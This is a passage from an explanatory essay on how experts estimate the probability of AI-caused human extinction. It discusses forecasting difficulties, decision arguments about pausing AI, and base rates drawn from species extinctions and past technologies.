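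The last problem is particularly hard to solve. Harford recalls the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions, which is to define an outcome, set a deadline and wait. This doesn't work well for extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened, and survival would prove very little. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction per decade, another gives 0.1%, and you trust them equally. After a decade without extinction, your confidence in the more worried forecaster should fall only from 50% to about 47%. After seven decades, it should still be about one in three.

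The Automatic AI Risks Outlook tries to get around this by including questions about smaller disasters, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage. People can check those forecasts, and small disasters may reveal something about large ones. But in the check on the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no link to how worried they were about the long run, so a good record on small disasters may not settle who is right about extinction.

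Harford also doubts that an accurate probability would help much. He recalls strategic planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but didn't think seriously about whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops. Similarly, a government that knew the chance of extinction was 10% still wouldn't know whether to spend money on vaccines, computer security or alignment research.

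### Why people give numbers anyway

As AI Impacts argued in defence of its survey, any decision about AI assumes something about the risk. Suppose a pause would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction but delay medical advances that would have saved a million people. With about 8 billion people alive, the pause would save more lives than it lost if the risk were above 0.125%. A minister who rejected the pause in order to save lives would be acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if they insisted that nobody could know it. If the minister stated an estimate, other people could at least challenge it.

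Describing the risk in words doesn't avoid the problem either, because "AI could kill everyone" is compatible with a risk of one in a million and with a risk of 90%. Gold accepts that subjective probabilities can be useful for comparing and updating beliefs, and objects mainly to announcing them to a public that will mistake them for measurements. That is a fair complaint about presentation, and Hinton has dealt with it by calling such estimates, including his own, gut feelings. Hubinger qualified his estimate with "I personally think", but few headlines included those words.

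The lack of evidence should also make people less sure of very low estimates. Marcus knows of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone, and Michael trusts markets and governments to keep the harm under control. Like Hubinger's, these are judgements about something that has never happened. The critics are right that nobody can confidently distinguish 10% from 5% or 20%, but they would have much less support for concluding that the risk is negligible.

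Some decisions don't need a precise figure, though. In the example of the pause, a 1% risk and a 20% risk lead to the same choice. Governments can also start strengthening society's resilience without agreeing on a p(doom). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani call that resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence, and they expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects.

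### Looking for a base rate

Forecasters often start from a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases, and then adjust it. To estimate how likely a new restaurant is to close within a year, for example, they could start with the share of earlier new restaurants that did. With AI, it is hard to decide which past cases are similar.

One option is to treat humanity as an ordinary mammal species. If a typical species lasts between one million and ten million years, its chance of dying out in any one decade is between about one in 100,000 and one in a million. Hubinger's estimate is at least 10,000 times the higher of these figures. But the mammal record mostly reflects dangers such as disease, changes in climate and competition with other animals. It includes no species that built something more intelligent than itself, so it provides almost no evidence about the risk Hubinger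 has in mind.

In 2023 Zachary Freitas-Groff looked instead for cases that resembled the arrival of a newly capable species. His reference classes gave rates from 0 to 67%. The range is wide partly because newcomers affect different species very differently. Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans spread into their territory, while rats and pigeons have thrived near us. Anyone using such cases has to decide whether humans facing superintelligence would be more like Neanderthals or more like pigeons. They also have to choose a period, because many extinctions that followed the arrival of humans took far longer than the ten years in Hubinger's estimate.

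A sceptic might object that AI is not a species and compare it with earlier technologies, none of which has killed everyone. For an event that has never happened, a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace adds two to the number of past cases and divides 1 by the result to estimate the chance that the event will happen in the next case. If you count ten earlier technologies as important enough to compare with AI, the rule gives about 8%. If you count a thousand inventions, it gives 0.1%. The eightyfold difference comes entirely from what counts as a case. The historical record may also be too reassuring, because nobody would be here to compile it if an earlier technology had caused extinction.

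Someone who averages the comparisons still has to decide how much weight to give each one. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that AI resembles the species in Freitas-Groff's 67% class, and otherwise treat the risk as practically zero. Their estimate is about 13%, slightly above Hubinger's minimum. If they lower the 20% to 2%, the estimate falls to 1.3%. The base rates stay the same, so the drop comes entirely from the change in their opinion about whether AI will behave like a rival species or like another tool. The sceptics and worried experts in the earlier studies disagreed about much the same thing, and they can't work out which comparison is right by counting past extinctions.
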